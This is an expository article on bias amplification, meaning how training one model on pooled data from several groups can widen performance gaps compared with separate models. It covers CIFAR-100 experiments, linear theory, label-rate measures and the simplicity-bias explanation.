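# Bias amplification in models trained on pooled data from several groups

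## One model for all groups or one model for each

Machine-learning models often work better for some groups than for others, such as for lighter faces than for darker ones, or for photographs from rich households than from poor ones. Bias amplification occurs when training widens this gap. A single model trained on the combined data of several groups can have a larger performance gap between them than separate models of the same kind, each trained on one group. Researchers have found the effect in image classifiers and derived it in small linear models, and it can occur even when the groups are the same size.

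Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, constructed a clear example from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. Their easy group contained flowers and aquatic mammals, which a neural network tells apart almost without error. Their hard group contained medium-sized mammals and carnivores, which the same network confuses much more often. They combined the groups into a single task with two labels, one for flowers and carnivores and the other for aquatic mammals and medium-sized mammals. When they trained a separate network on each group, the network for the easy group was more accurate. When they trained one network on both groups, the accuracy gap between the groups was larger, mostly because accuracy on the hard group was lower than when that group had its own network.

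The pooled model is a network trained on data from both groups, and the pooled gap is the difference between its performance on one group and on the other. The separate models are networks trained on one group each, and the separate gap is the difference between their performance. The amplification ratio is the pooled gap divided by the separate gap. A ratio above 1 means that pooling has amplified the gap. Pooling sometimes narrows the gap instead, which gives a ratio below 1.

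### The basic machinery

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the model's outputs come close to the known answers, called labels, on a collection of examples called the training data. Performance is measured on new examples, the test data, because a large enough model can memorise its training data. In the CIFAR-100 case, the pooled network scored perfectly on the training images of both groups, and the gap existed only on test images.

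A group is any part of the data defined by something other than the label, such as the race annotators assigned to a face or a household's income. In classification, the performance gap between groups is usually a difference in accuracy. In the linear theory, it is a difference in test risk, which is the expected squared distance between the model's prediction and the noise-free true answer.

Most of the theory uses linear regression. Each example is a list of numbers $x$, its features, together with a numerical label $y$. The model multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is $x^\top w$. Training on $n$ examples picks the weights with the smallest average squared error:

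$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i^\top w - y_i)^2$$

Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i^\top w - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The ridge penalty is a form of regularisation, which means any method that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A large $\lambda$ pulls all the weights towards zero, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares. A model with more trainable parameters than training examples is overparameterised. Many settings of its weights then fit the training data perfectly, and ridge regression with a vanishing $\lambda$ gives the one with the smallest weights overall.

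For a pooled model, the sum runs over the examples of both groups, and the model has a single $w$. If the groups follow different labelling rules, their true weights differ and no single $w$ can be right for both. If the rules are the same, one $w$ could be right for both, and any gap between the groups must have another source, such as noisier labels or more widely spread features in one group.

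### Two usual suspects

One common explanation for a performance gap is a shortage of examples from the affected group. Training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that supplies three per cent of them has little effect on the result, and a model can score well overall while performing badly on that group. Later papers often cite the poor performance on darker-skinned women that Buolamwini and Gebru found in their 2018 audit of commercial face-recognition systems.

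The other possible cause is a spurious correlation, in which a feature goes along with the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, mention a pneumonia detector that worked only on X-rays from certain hospitals. Group membership can also be such a feature. If most of the women in a set of pictures are cooking and most of the men are not, a classifier trained to recognize cooking can get most of the pictures right by detecting women, but it will fail on the men who cook.

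Balanced data have neither fault, because the groups are equally large and contain the same mix of labels. The CIFAR-100 task is balanced in this way, so knowing an image's group doesn't help predict its label, yet the gap still widens. The remaining difference is that one group is harder than the other. Bell and Sagun attribute the widening to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. They may well be right about their networks, but simplicity bias in this sense can't be the only cause. Subramonian and colleagues derived amplification on balanced data in ridge regression, whose solution comes from a formula that involves no order of learning.

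Matching the labels across groups may not remove all the bias from a dataset of real photographs. Tianlu Wang and colleagues argued in 2019 that models trained on balanced datasets stay biased because of correlations with things nobody has labelled, such as objects in the background. The linear theory doesn't have this uncertainty, because the theorist specifies the whole distribution of the data. This is a good reason to want evidence from both theory and real photographs.

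### Two meanings of one phrase

"Bias amplification" had an established meaning before anyone compared pooled with separate models. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied systems that describe what is going on in a picture, and counted how often each activity went with a man or a woman. The cook was a woman in about 66 per cent of the training images of cooking, but in 84 per cent of the system's descriptions of new cooking images. A 2024 survey by Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, credits the phrase to this work and defines it in the same way, as a difference in prediction rates beyond the difference already in the training data.

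This can be called label-rate amplification. It concerns which answers a model gives to a group, whereas the pooled-versus-separate comparison concerns how many of the answers are right. Either amplification or a performance gap between groups can occur without the other. In an example from *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), 30 of the 40 women in a set of pictures are painting, but only 10 of the 40 men are. A crude classifier might answer "painting" for every woman and "not painting" for every man. This would raise the rate for women from 75 per cent to 100, which is label-rate amplification at its most extreme. But the classifier would be right about 30 of the 40 women and 30 of the 40 men, so its performance gap would be zero.

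In the reverse case, suppose two groups have 100 test examples each, half of them positive. A pooled model makes 10 mistakes in one group and 30 in the other, split evenly between false positives and false negatives. It therefore predicts "positive" for half of each group, which matches the true rate, so label-rate amplification is zero. But its accuracy is 90 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other, a gap of 20 points. If the gap between separate models had been 10 points, the amplification ratio would be 2.

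Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial groups by inverting some of the images in a dataset, and controlled how strongly inversion correlated with the label. They found no amplification when inversion carried no information about the label, whereas Bell and Sagun report amplification under that same condition. The two results are compatible because Hall and colleagues measured label rates, which did not differ between the groups in the data, so the model had no difference to exaggerate.

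Causal statistics has a "bias amplification" of its own, which Wang and Russakovsky set aside as largely distinct.

### How the idea changed

Wang and Russakovsky kept the label-rate sense but corrected how Zhao and colleagues had measured it. They also objected that "gender bias" was vague because it could mean that a system assigns gender in a biased way or that it performs unequally for different genders. They argued that these are different harms and that confusing them leads to the wrong remedy. Hall and colleagues then varied model size, amount of data and training time, and found that each changed the degree of label-rate amplification. Amplification therefore depended on a model's design as well as its data, though the measure still used the data as its standard.

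Theorists had meanwhile begun to ask why a model might serve one group worse even without a false clue. In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) described two groups as overlapping clouds of points, each with its own labelling rule, and calculated how accurate a single linear classifier would be on each. They gave the example of a drug trial in which women are fewer and more variable than men, and the drug works under slightly different conditions for the two sexes. The model's bias depended on the relative size of the groups, the width of each cloud, the similarity of the two rules and the amount of data per feature. They also considered whether to train one classifier or split the dataset, and favoured pooling because groups that differ can still share enough for a single classifier to do better on both, a gain called positive transfer.

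Bell and Sagun measured how much the gap between groups widens when one model is trained on all the groups instead of a separate model on each. They called this widening "difficulty amplification", which was perhaps the better name. Subramonian and colleagues, including Bell and Sagun, kept the measurement but returned to the term "bias amplification". For the reasons above, it is better treated as a different quantity from the one Zhao and colleagues measured, although Subramonian and colleagues present it as a stronger version of that earlier finding.

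Newer work derives formulas for each group's test risk under pooled and separate ridge models. The formulas are exact in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow large together. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checked their answers against simulations. The newer results are proved, and they cover label noise and model size, which the earlier theory left out. However, they apply only to a simple model, which at its closest to a neural network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity.

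Two other theories describe what happens during training. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, used the same clouds of points and showed that a classifier can favour one group early in training and the other later. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, studied data in which one group is far larger and bounded the extra training a model needs to learn what is specific to the smaller group. They also use the term "bias amplification", but measure it against a model trained on the majority alone. They judged that a general theory that doesn't depend on the type of model "remains largely open".

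The older meaning of bias amplification is still in use alongside the newer one. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of students who are still learning English, defines amplification using the difference in high-score rates between those students and others. It is the difference in the model's output minus the difference in the labelled data.

### Why separate models are the yardstick

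When a model trained on pooled data performs ten points worse on one group than on another, the gap may come from the pooling or from the data itself. For example, one group's images may be blurred, which would lower any model's performance on them. If separate models trained on each group still differ by nine points, most of the gap exists without pooling, but if they differ by only two, most of it appeared when the groups were combined in one training set.

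Bell and Sagun tried to estimate the difficulty of image classes from the data alone, but the distance between class averages explained almost nothing about which pairs a network would confuse. Different kinds of model also ranked the pairs differently. On their account, difficulty depends on both the data and the model, so the fair comparison for a pooled network is the same kind of network trained on each group alone. This comparison isolates the effect of training the groups together. Subramonian and colleagues describe the gap between groups under separate training as the bias in the data alone, which goes a little too far, since another type of model would give a different gap.

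Anyone who has group labels on the training and test data can use separate models to measure bias amplification, even if those models are never deployed. They often can't be deployed, because using them requires knowing the group of every new case, and that information may be missing or improper to collect.

With two equal groups, each separate model trains on half as many examples as the pooled model, so the comparison changes the amount of data as well as whether the groups are trained together. The smaller training sets seem not to have caused the CIFAR-100 result, because the separate models had higher average accuracy despite them. In the linear theory, however, halving the examples doubles the number of features per example, and test risk can depend sharply on that number. A high amplification ratio may therefore come from an unusually wide gap between groups under the pooled model,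 or from a gap between the separate models that happens to be narrow at half the data.

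## How the amplification is measured

Bell and Sagun work with accuracies and keep the sign of each gap. Call the groups A and B, let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the separate models and $f$ the pooled model, and write $\mathrm{acc}_A(f)$ for the accuracy of $f$ on test examples from group A. Then

$$\text{separate gap} = \mathrm{acc}_A(f_A) - \mathrm{acc}_B(f_B)$$

$$\text{pooled gap} = \mathrm{acc}_A(f) - \mathrm{acc}_B(f)$$

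$$\text{amplification ratio} = \frac{\text{pooled gap}}{\text{separate gap}}$$

Swapping the group names flips both signs but doesn't change the ratio. A negative ratio means that the group that is ahead under separate training is behind under pooled training.

Subramonian and colleagues use test risk instead of accuracy and drop the sign. For a group $s$ with true weights $w_s^*$, the test risk of a model is

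$$R_s(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - x^\top w_s^*)^2 \,\big|\, s\big]$$

and the gaps are

$$\text{separate gap} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}R_B(f_B) - \mathbb{E}R_A(f_A)\,\big|, \qquad \text{pooled gap} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}R_B(f) - \mathbb{E}R_A(f)\,\big|$$

The outer expectations average over random training sets, and the absolute value comes after the averaging. Simulations of these quantities have to keep that order. Suppose the true gap is zero and a single run measures it with a typical error of 1 point. Over many runs, the absolute value of the average goes to zero, but the average of the absolute values approaches about 0.8 points, entirely because of noise.

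Noisy labels can raise test risk only by making the trained weights worse. On real data, wrong labels in the test set also lower measured accuracy, even for a perfect model.

### The protocol

Bell and Sagun first make every group the same size by randomly discarding examples within each label. Where there are enough examples, they also give every group the same mix of labels. They then train several networks on each group alone, starting each network from different random weights, and calculate the difference in average test accuracy between groups. Next they train the same number of new networks on the combined data and calculate that difference again. For the CIFAR-100 task, they also redraw the split between training and test images ten times.

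The repetition is necessary because a gap is noisier than the accuracies behind it. If each of the four average accuracies has an independent error of half a point, each gap has an error of about 0.7 points. For gaps of 12 and 10 points, the ratio is then 1.2, give or take 0.11. Wang and Russakovsky saw a similar problem with other fairness measures. Over five runs on photographs of faces, three network designs ranked consistently on average precision, a measure of predictive performance, but their fairness scores overlapped too much to rank. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness result without error bars.

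One task gives one ratio. To characterise a type of network, Bell and Sagun built 30 tasks out of different CIFAR-100 classes and fitted a line through the results:

$$\text{pooled gap}_i = k \times \text{separate gap}_i + \text{controls}_i + \text{error}_i$$

The slope $k$ is the estimated amplification ratio. The controls measure how easily the network distinguishes classes from different groups, such as flowers and medium-sized mammals. They are included because a four-class task allows confusions that neither two-class task does.

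A slope is not the same as the average of the 30 ratios. In the simplest case, a line through the origin with no controls, least squares gives

$$\hat k = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, p_i}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\cdot\frac{p_i}{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ and $p_i$ are the separate and pooled gaps in task $i$. This is an average of the individual ratios, weighted by the square of the separate gap. A task with a separate gap of 10 points counts a hundred times as much as one with a gap of 1 point.

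### A worked example

Suppose the separate models reach 90 per cent accuracy on group A and 80 per cent on group B, so the separate gap is 10 points. The table shows four possible results for the pooled model.

| Pooled accuracy on A | Pooled accuracy on B | Pooled gap, A minus B | Signed ratio | Absolute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 79 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 84 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 92 | −12 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
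| 82 | 78 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first row, group A gains a point, group B loses one, and the gap widens, which is the case most people have in mind. In the second row, the ratio is also above 1, but both groups do better than they did with their own models, with A gaining 5 points and B gaining 4. Few people would call this a harm to group B, and fewer would go back to separate models because of it.

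The two definitions disagree on the third row, where pooling has put group B ahead by 12 points. Under the absolute version, this is amplification of the same size as in the first row. Bell and Sagun's signed version gives −1.2, which doesn't count as amplification. The absolute version doesn't show which group is favoured, so it needs to be reported with both groups' test risks. On a smooth curve of the absolute gap against model size, however, a change of favoured group appears as a point where the gap touches zero.

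In the last row, the ratio looks excellent even though both groups did worse. Group A fell by 8 points and group B by 2, so the gap shrank mainly because the better-served group got worse. Neither a gap nor a ratio of gaps shows how well the model performs on the worst-off group. Bell and Sagun acknowledge worst-group performance as an alternative measure, and there is little reason not to report it too, since it can be computed from the same test runs.

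With three or more groups, each pair has its own ratio, and the ratios can differ. If the groups' accuracies are 90%, 85% and 80% with separate training and 90%, 88% and 78% with pooled training, pooling shrinks the gap between the first two groups from 5 points to 2 but widens the gap between the first and third from 10 to 12. Bell and Sagun found this problem with photographs of faces, where the result depended on which group they used as the reference.

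### Where the ratio misleads

The ratio is least trustworthy when the separate gap is small. If the separate accuracies are 85.2 and 85.0 and the pooled gap is 3 points, the ratio is 15. If measurement error had moved the separate gap to 0.1, the ratio would be 30, and at −0.1 it would be −30. The difference between the gaps would change only from 2.8 to 2.9 or 3.1 points. A huge ratio may therefore mean only that the groups' separate accuracies were almost tied. In the linear theory, an exact tie can occur for particular settings of the data. Subramonian and colleagues' simulated estimates also tend to vary more where they are larger.

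Fitting a slope over many tasks largely removes this problem, since nearly tied tasks get almost no weight. But least squares assumes that the quantity on the horizontal axis is exact, and the separate gap is an estimate, so random error in it flattens the slope. If the true separate gaps have a root mean square of 6 points and the measurement error is 2 points, the slope through the origin shrinks by a factor of $36/(36+4) = 0.9$, and a true ratio of 1.1 comes out as 0.99. Error in the pooled gap only adds scatter. In this simple case, the flattening makes amplification harder to find, so it can't explain the slope of 1.19 that Bell and Sagun found for one large network, though it might partly explain the 0.84 they found for a small one. Their control variables are also estimates, which makes their regression more complicated than this case. More runs per task would reduce the error.

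An experimenter can't remove the difference in training data by shrinking the pooled set. With 1,000 examples per group, a pooled set of 1,000 would match the size of each separate set but contain only 500 examples from each group. No design keeps both the total and the number per group fixed, so the ratio always mixes the effect of adding another group's data with the effect of changing the amount of data. Subramonian and colleagues find that, in the linear theory with plentiful features, the separate gap peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of examples in one group. The pooled gap peaks at a different model size, so the ratio drops below 1 where the separate gap, its denominator, peaks.

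Bell and Sagun's separate networks had higher average accuracy, but this counts against the explanation only if they measured that accuracy on networks trained on a single group. Their account of the CIFAR-100 tasks is not quite clear on this. The figure captions refer to single-group training, but judging by the method description, they appear to have taken the accuracy for each pair of classes from a network trained on all the coarse classes, with the irrelevant outputs masked. In that case, the "separate" network would have seen far more images than the pooled one, so its higher accuracy would be unsurprising.

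### Measures of label rates

Label-rate measures need no separate models, because they compare a model's answers with the labels in the data. Zhao and colleagues start from a bias score. For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, it is the share of that activity's images in which the person has that gender:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c$ counts images. They keep the pairs in which the gender has more than an even share in the training data, and average the rise in the score from the training labels to the model's output on new images. Over 212 activities the average rise was 0.050, and for activities that already leaned more than 70 per cent towards one gender it was 0.072. Men were 40 per cent of the people serving in the training images and 12 per cent in the predictions. The method is cheap, since the new images don't need labels.

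Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in the older measure. One arises when a group is common in the data overall. The photographs in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, show about two and a half times as many men as women. Men appear in 56 per cent of the pictures with ovens, so the older measure counts ovens as associated with men, although men appear with ovens less often than their overall numbers would predict. When the model associated ovens with women, the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

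The measure also does not separate errors in predicting the object from errors in predicting gender. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70 per cent in the data to 83 per cent in the predictions because the model guessed "man" too often when a keyboard was present. In pictures of men, it found too few keyboards. Even the average amplification on COCO came mostly from poor calibration. The model predicted "man" for 75.6 per cent of the pictures, when the true figure was 71.2 per cent. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the decision threshold to match the true figure, the average fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

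Their own measure, directional bias amplification, treats each direction separately. For the influence of group on task it is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t} \pm\Big[P(\hat T_t \mid A_a) - P(T_t \mid A_a)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of groups, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tasks, $T_t$ the true label and $\hat T_t$ the predicted one. The sign is plus if group $a$ and task $t$ occur together more often than chance would give, and minus otherwise. A second version swaps the roles of group and task.

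The directional measure can distinguish between classifiers with the same accuracy gap, as the painting example shows. Of 40 women, 30 are painting. Suppose a classifier classifies every man correctly but misclassifies 4 women. If all 4 errors are false positives, it predicts painting for 85 per cent of the women. If all 4 are false negatives, it predicts painting for 65 per cent. The accuracy gap is 10 points either way, but the directional measure is +0.05 in the first case and −0.05 in the second, because only the first exaggerates the association in the data. A low score on the directional measure does not guarantee fairness, however. Wang and Russakovsky computed it for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found almost no amplification but a large racial difference in false positives.

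### When label rates move

Hall and colleagues used the directional measure in their experiments with inverted images. They randomly split the classes of an image collection into positive and negative, then inverted positive images at a rate of $1/2 - \epsilon$ and negative ones at $1/2 + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, for instance, they inverted 20 per cent of the positives and 80 per cent of the negatives. They ran each setting with 20 random assignments of classes to labels and reported confidence intervals.

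Amplification appeared consistently at intermediate values of $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 1/2$, where inversion determines the label, there was no amplification on simple pictures of clothing because the bias was already at its maximum. On CIFAR-100, amplification was negative at this value, probably because a network can't always detect that a photograph is inverted.

The finding of no amplification at $\epsilon = 0$ is weaker evidence than it seems. When group and label are unrelated, the plus and minus signs in the formula depend only on chance fluctuations in the sample. A network that consistently favoured inverted images would score positive in some runs and negative in others, so its average score would be close to zero despite that preference. The two groups also contain the same kinds of picture and are presumably about equally hard, so there is little difference in difficulty for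 pooling to widen.

When group and class were correlated, amplification was high for very small networks, fell as they grew, and rose again for very large ones. It was highest with intermediate amounts of training data. During training, it was strongest early on, when the network had learned to recognize inversion but not yet the objects. To check whether this order of learning explained the early amplification, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict inversion and the object served as the group. The network then damped the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. In another test, they blended a "group" picture with a "class" picture and varied the mixture. The network damped the bias when the group was hard to see and amplified it when the group picture dominated. Label-rate amplification thus seems to depend on the group being easier to recognize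 than the class. These results all come from two-way image classification with two artificial groups.

### Balanced labels, hidden clues

On perfectly balanced data, the older measures are zero by construction. Zhao and colleagues' average includes only pairs in which a gender has more than an even share, and balanced data has no such pairs. In the directional formula, every term gets a minus sign, and the changes in probability cancel because the probabilities of the possible answers add up to one. To detect the unlabelled clues that can remain in such data, Tianlu Wang and colleagues trained a second model, called an attacker, to guess gender from the task labels and then from the network's predictions. They measured amplification as how much better the attacker did with the predictions than with the labels.

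Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, added direction to this idea. To measure the influence of gender on the task, they train one attacker to guess the true task label from gender and another to guess the network's prediction from gender. If the attackers score $\Psi^D$ and $\Psi^M$, directional predictability amplification is

$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\Psi^M - \Psi^D}{\Psi^M + \Psi^D}$$

Before the true labels are compared with the model's predictions, random errors are added to the labels until they are as inaccurate as the predictions. This keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as bias.

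The measure was tested on 6,156 COCO pictures in which each of 12 objects appeared equally often with men and women. More and more of the person was hidden, so the network had to predict gender from the surroundings. The older measures stayed at exactly zero, while the new one, applied to the influence of objects on gender predictions, rose from 0.023 to 0.104. In one example the network relied on skis and ski poles, which were not among the labelled objects.

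The normalisation keeps the score between −1 and 1, but small denominators are still a problem. A rise from 0 to 0.05 scores the maximum of 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03. Tokas and colleagues consider this a virtue because they think introducing bias into clean data is worse than adding to existing bias. They concede that the older directional measure suits some data better. For example, if 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get a job, the hiring rates are equal, but their measure counts the data as biased because the four combinations of gender and hiring outcome differ in size.

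This measure can't replace the amplification ratio either. The earlier pooled model with accuracies of 90 and 70 per cent predicted "positive" for half of each group, so the attacker would learn nothing from its predictions. The model would score zero whatever the separate models had done.

### A current application

*BRIDGE the Gap* applies a label-rate measure to short written answers to a Californian science test for eighth-graders, which a language model marks 0, 1 or 2. About 14 per cent of the answers come from English learners. The measure, which here compares rates of the top mark, splits into errors of two kinds:

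$$\text{amplification} = (\text{FP}_N - \text{FP}_E) + (\text{FN}_E - \text{FN}_N)$$

FP is the share of a group's answers that wrongly get the top mark, and FN is the share that wrongly miss it. $E$ stands for the English learners and $N$ for everyone else. Across five test questions, with ten training runs each, the amplification was between 0.007 and 0.016. These amounts are small in absolute terms, but they widened the existing difference by 3 to 9 per cent and were statistically significant on every question.

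The proposed remedy adds synthetic top-scoring answers that combine the content of other students' work with the writing style of English learners. With 20 such answers per question, amplification on the first question fell from 0.0097 to −0.0014, and accuracy hardly changed. On the fourth question, amplification rose slightly, from 0.0156 to 0.0170. The spread between runs was often as large as the effect.

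None of this shows whether training on both groups together caused the disparity, because there are no models trained on each group separately to compare with. Training them would be hard because the experiments imitate a shortage of data by using only 1 per cent of the available answers. That leaves roughly 210 answers from English learners per question, few of them with the top mark. Cutting the other group to the same size would leave both separate models with too little data, and keeping it larger would mean that the gap between them partly reflected the difference in sample size.

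## Experiments with balanced image data

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 photographs in 20 coarse classes of 3,000 each, which is enough to train separate models. An experimenter can treat any two coarse classes as a group and train a network to tell them apart. Bell and Sagun chose the classes to control how hard this task would be for each group.

Researchers measured how well a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, distinguished every pair of coarse classes. It was most accurate on the easy group's pair, flowers and aquatic mammals, and least accurate on the hard group's pair, medium-sized mammals and carnivores.

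The pooled network learned the easy group's training images much faster than the hard group's, though it eventually fitted both. On test images, the pooled gap peaked after a few training steps, fell slightly and settled above the separate gap. Clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST gave a similar result, with trousers and sneakers as the easy group and T-shirts and shirts as the hard one. For handwritten letters, with Q and X as the easy group and I and L as the hard one, the pooled gap also peaked early, but it then dropped below the separate gap before ending slightly above it.

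The separate networks' higher average accuracy suggests that dataset size did not cause the wider gap, provided each network was trained on only one group. A more serious concern is that the pooled task is harder than either separate task. A network that only distinguishes carnivores from medium-sized mammals can't mistake a bear for a seal, but the pooled network can, and this counts as an error. The pooled network can also mistake a beaver for a raccoon, but this doesn't count as an error because the two share a label. Some of the hard group's lost accuracy may come from these new confusions.

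Combining classes this way is also unlike most real cases. Flowers and carnivores share a label only because the experimenters grouped them, so learning about one teaches the network almost nothing about the other. With demographic groups, the same label usually means much the same thing. For example, "stove" refers to the same kind of object in rich and poor kitchens. Pooling the two groups in CIFAR-100 therefore offers unusually little benefit.

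### How firm the ratio is

A single task built from the easiest and hardest pairs could be an outlier. Across 30 tasks, Bell and Sagun fitted a slope of 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller network with two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns.

The appendix describes the error bars on these slopes as standard errors, so the ± is presumably one standard error and not a 95 per cent interval. The ResNet-18 slope is only 1.6 standard errors above 1. With 30 tasks and five fitted coefficients, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.44, and a network with a true ratio of 1 would produce a slope at least this far from 1 about one time in eight. LeNet's slope is four standard errors below 1, with an interval from about 0.76 to 0.92. Taken alone, these slopes are stronger evidence of deamplification in LeNet, the smaller network,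 than of amplification in ResNet-18.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the usual standard error assumes that the points are independent. Each of the 30 tasks uses four of the 20 coarse classes, so each class appears in six tasks on average, and an unusual class will affect several points on the line at once.

The printed regression formula also most likely contains a notation error. Two of its four controls appear to be the accuracies on the two groups. The difference between those accuracies is exactly the separate gap, so the slope would have no unique value. The accompanying text describes different controls.

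### What changes the ratio

Bell and Sagun repeated the regression for a range of models, so the evidence for amplification comes from more than one slope. The simplest models were a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) and networks without convolutions. LeNet and AlexNet were more complex, followed by ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. The last two models were small classifiers trained on features from large networks that other researchers had already trained, one of them on a billion Instagram pictures.

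The ratio tended to rise with a model's average accuracy. The accurate models amplified the gap, while some of the simpler ones narrowed it. Bell and Sagun suggest that a very simple model may do about equally badly on every group, which would shrink the pooled gap without helping any group. If so, LeNet's ratio of 0.84 is not a reason to prefer it.

Widening a ResNet-18, which means adding pattern detectors to each layer, reduced amplification, and the ratio fell quickly to almost 1. Bell and Sagun compare this with 2020 work by Sagawa and colleagues, who found that extra parameters hurt the worst-off group when the data were unbalanced and helped it as the groups became more equal. In the linear theory, the effect of model size also depends on the number of features per example.

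Across the 30 tasks, the ratio also changed with training time, climbing to about 1.2 early on and then declining to a plateau a little above 1. Stopping early, a common way to prevent overfitting, would therefore leave the hard group further behind. The handwritten letters were an exception, since a network stopped partway through that task would have shown deamplification. Subramonian and colleagues predict that in overparameterised linear models the ratio instead starts near 1 and grows with training.

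The plateau is also slightly inconsistent with the headline figure of 1.19, which comes from the same type of network. The two results are compatible given a standard error of 0.12, but the amplification remaining after full training appears to be modest.

Bell and Sagun expected weight decay to increase amplification. Weight decay penalizes large weights, much as ridge regression does, and they reasoned that a stronger penalty would push the network further towards the group that was simpler for it to learn. Instead, it had almost no effect. They call this a surprising negative result and note that such penalties can be sensitive to the choice of model and dataset.

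A penalty on gradients did have an effect. The gradient here measures how sharply the network's output changes when the input picture changes slightly. The training loss $L$ becomes

$$L' = L + \lambda\big(\lVert \nabla_x f(x) \rVert_2 - C\big)^2$$

with $\lambda = 10$. The penalty pushes the size of the gradient towards $C$, so a low $C$ favours smooth, simple functions and a high $C$ more complex ones. For every value of $C$ they tried, the ratio fell below 1.

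### Simplicity bias

Bell and Sagun attribute their results to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to fit simple patterns first. They argue that this leads the network to favor the group with simpler patterns and to perform worse on the other group than it would if trained on that group alone.

The idea draws on earlier work about the order in which networks learn. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on tasks such as telling animals from objects and compared them at each step with a linear classifier. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights a little at a time. They asked how much of the network's success the linear classifier could account for, using

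$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

where $Y$ is the true label, $F$ the network's answer and $L$ the linear classifier's answer. The first term is the information that the network's answer gives about the label. The second is the information it still gives to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. If $\mu$ is nearly as large as the first term, the network has so far learned little that a linear classifier could not supply.

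On one task with CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100 but has ten classes, a linear classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the network's information about the label at the end of the first phase of training. An equally informative random classifier would have accounted for only 31 per cent. The network kept what it had learned in this phase even after it had fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that training continues this way, from simple functions to more and more complex ones, and they have some evidence for it.

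The preference for simple features can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial data in which a single threshold on one feature separates the labels, while other features need several thresholds. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, but scrambling all the complex ones did not lower it.

A bias toward simple features doesn't by itself imply a bias toward simple groups. In the artificial data, the simple feature works for every example, so a network can ignore the other features and still classify everything correctly. A network that has learned to recognize flowers still has to learn carnivores, and the CIFAR-100 network did, at least on its training images. For simplicity bias to explain the final test gap, learning flowers early must have a lasting effect on how well the network learns carnivores.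 Perhaps the network builds its general features around the easy group and then fits the hard group largely by memorizing it. This is plausible, and the finding that networks retain what they learn early gives it some support, but the accuracy curves don't show it happening.

The pooled gap stays above the separate gap, and across the 30 tasks the ratio is highest early in training, when simplicity bias should be strongest. These findings are better evidence that the groups compete than the easy group's faster learning. Faster learning does not prove competition, because a hard group would learn slowly even in a network of its own.

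The gradient penalty is harder to interpret. Bell and Sagun regard it as a counterweight to simplicity bias, which makes sense for high values of $C$. Low values should favour simple functions and so raise the ratio, but they lowered it too. Even the lowest value may have been high compared with the network's usual gradients. The penalty may also have lowered the ratio by making the network less accurate, since less accurate models tended to have lower ratios anyway. Given these results and the null result for weight decay, simplicity bias remains a reasonable hypothesis that partly fits the experiments.

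One problem is that "simple" has no independent definition here. A group counts as simple if the network is accurate on it, so the claim that networks favour simple groups is partly true by definition. However, this definition doesn't imply that pooling should make the difference between groups larger.

A sharper test would be to change the optimiser, the rule by which training updates the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, in two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and a pattern of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$. The idealised Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weaker ones first. If the order of learning causes amplification, retraining the CIFAR-100 networks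 with Muon should reduce the ratio. An unchanged ratio would be evidence against this explanation.

Another test would change the network itself. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on findings that trace this bias to ReLU, the simple function that most networks apply to each neuron's output. They used an automated search to look for better functions. On several kinds of problem, including tables of data, the search found functions that favoured more complexity and worked better. On images, the best functions were almost identical to those already in use. Removing the simplicity bias from an image network might therefore lower its accuracy while narrowing the gap. The test would also show whether the amplification comes from the network's design or from the order in which it learns.

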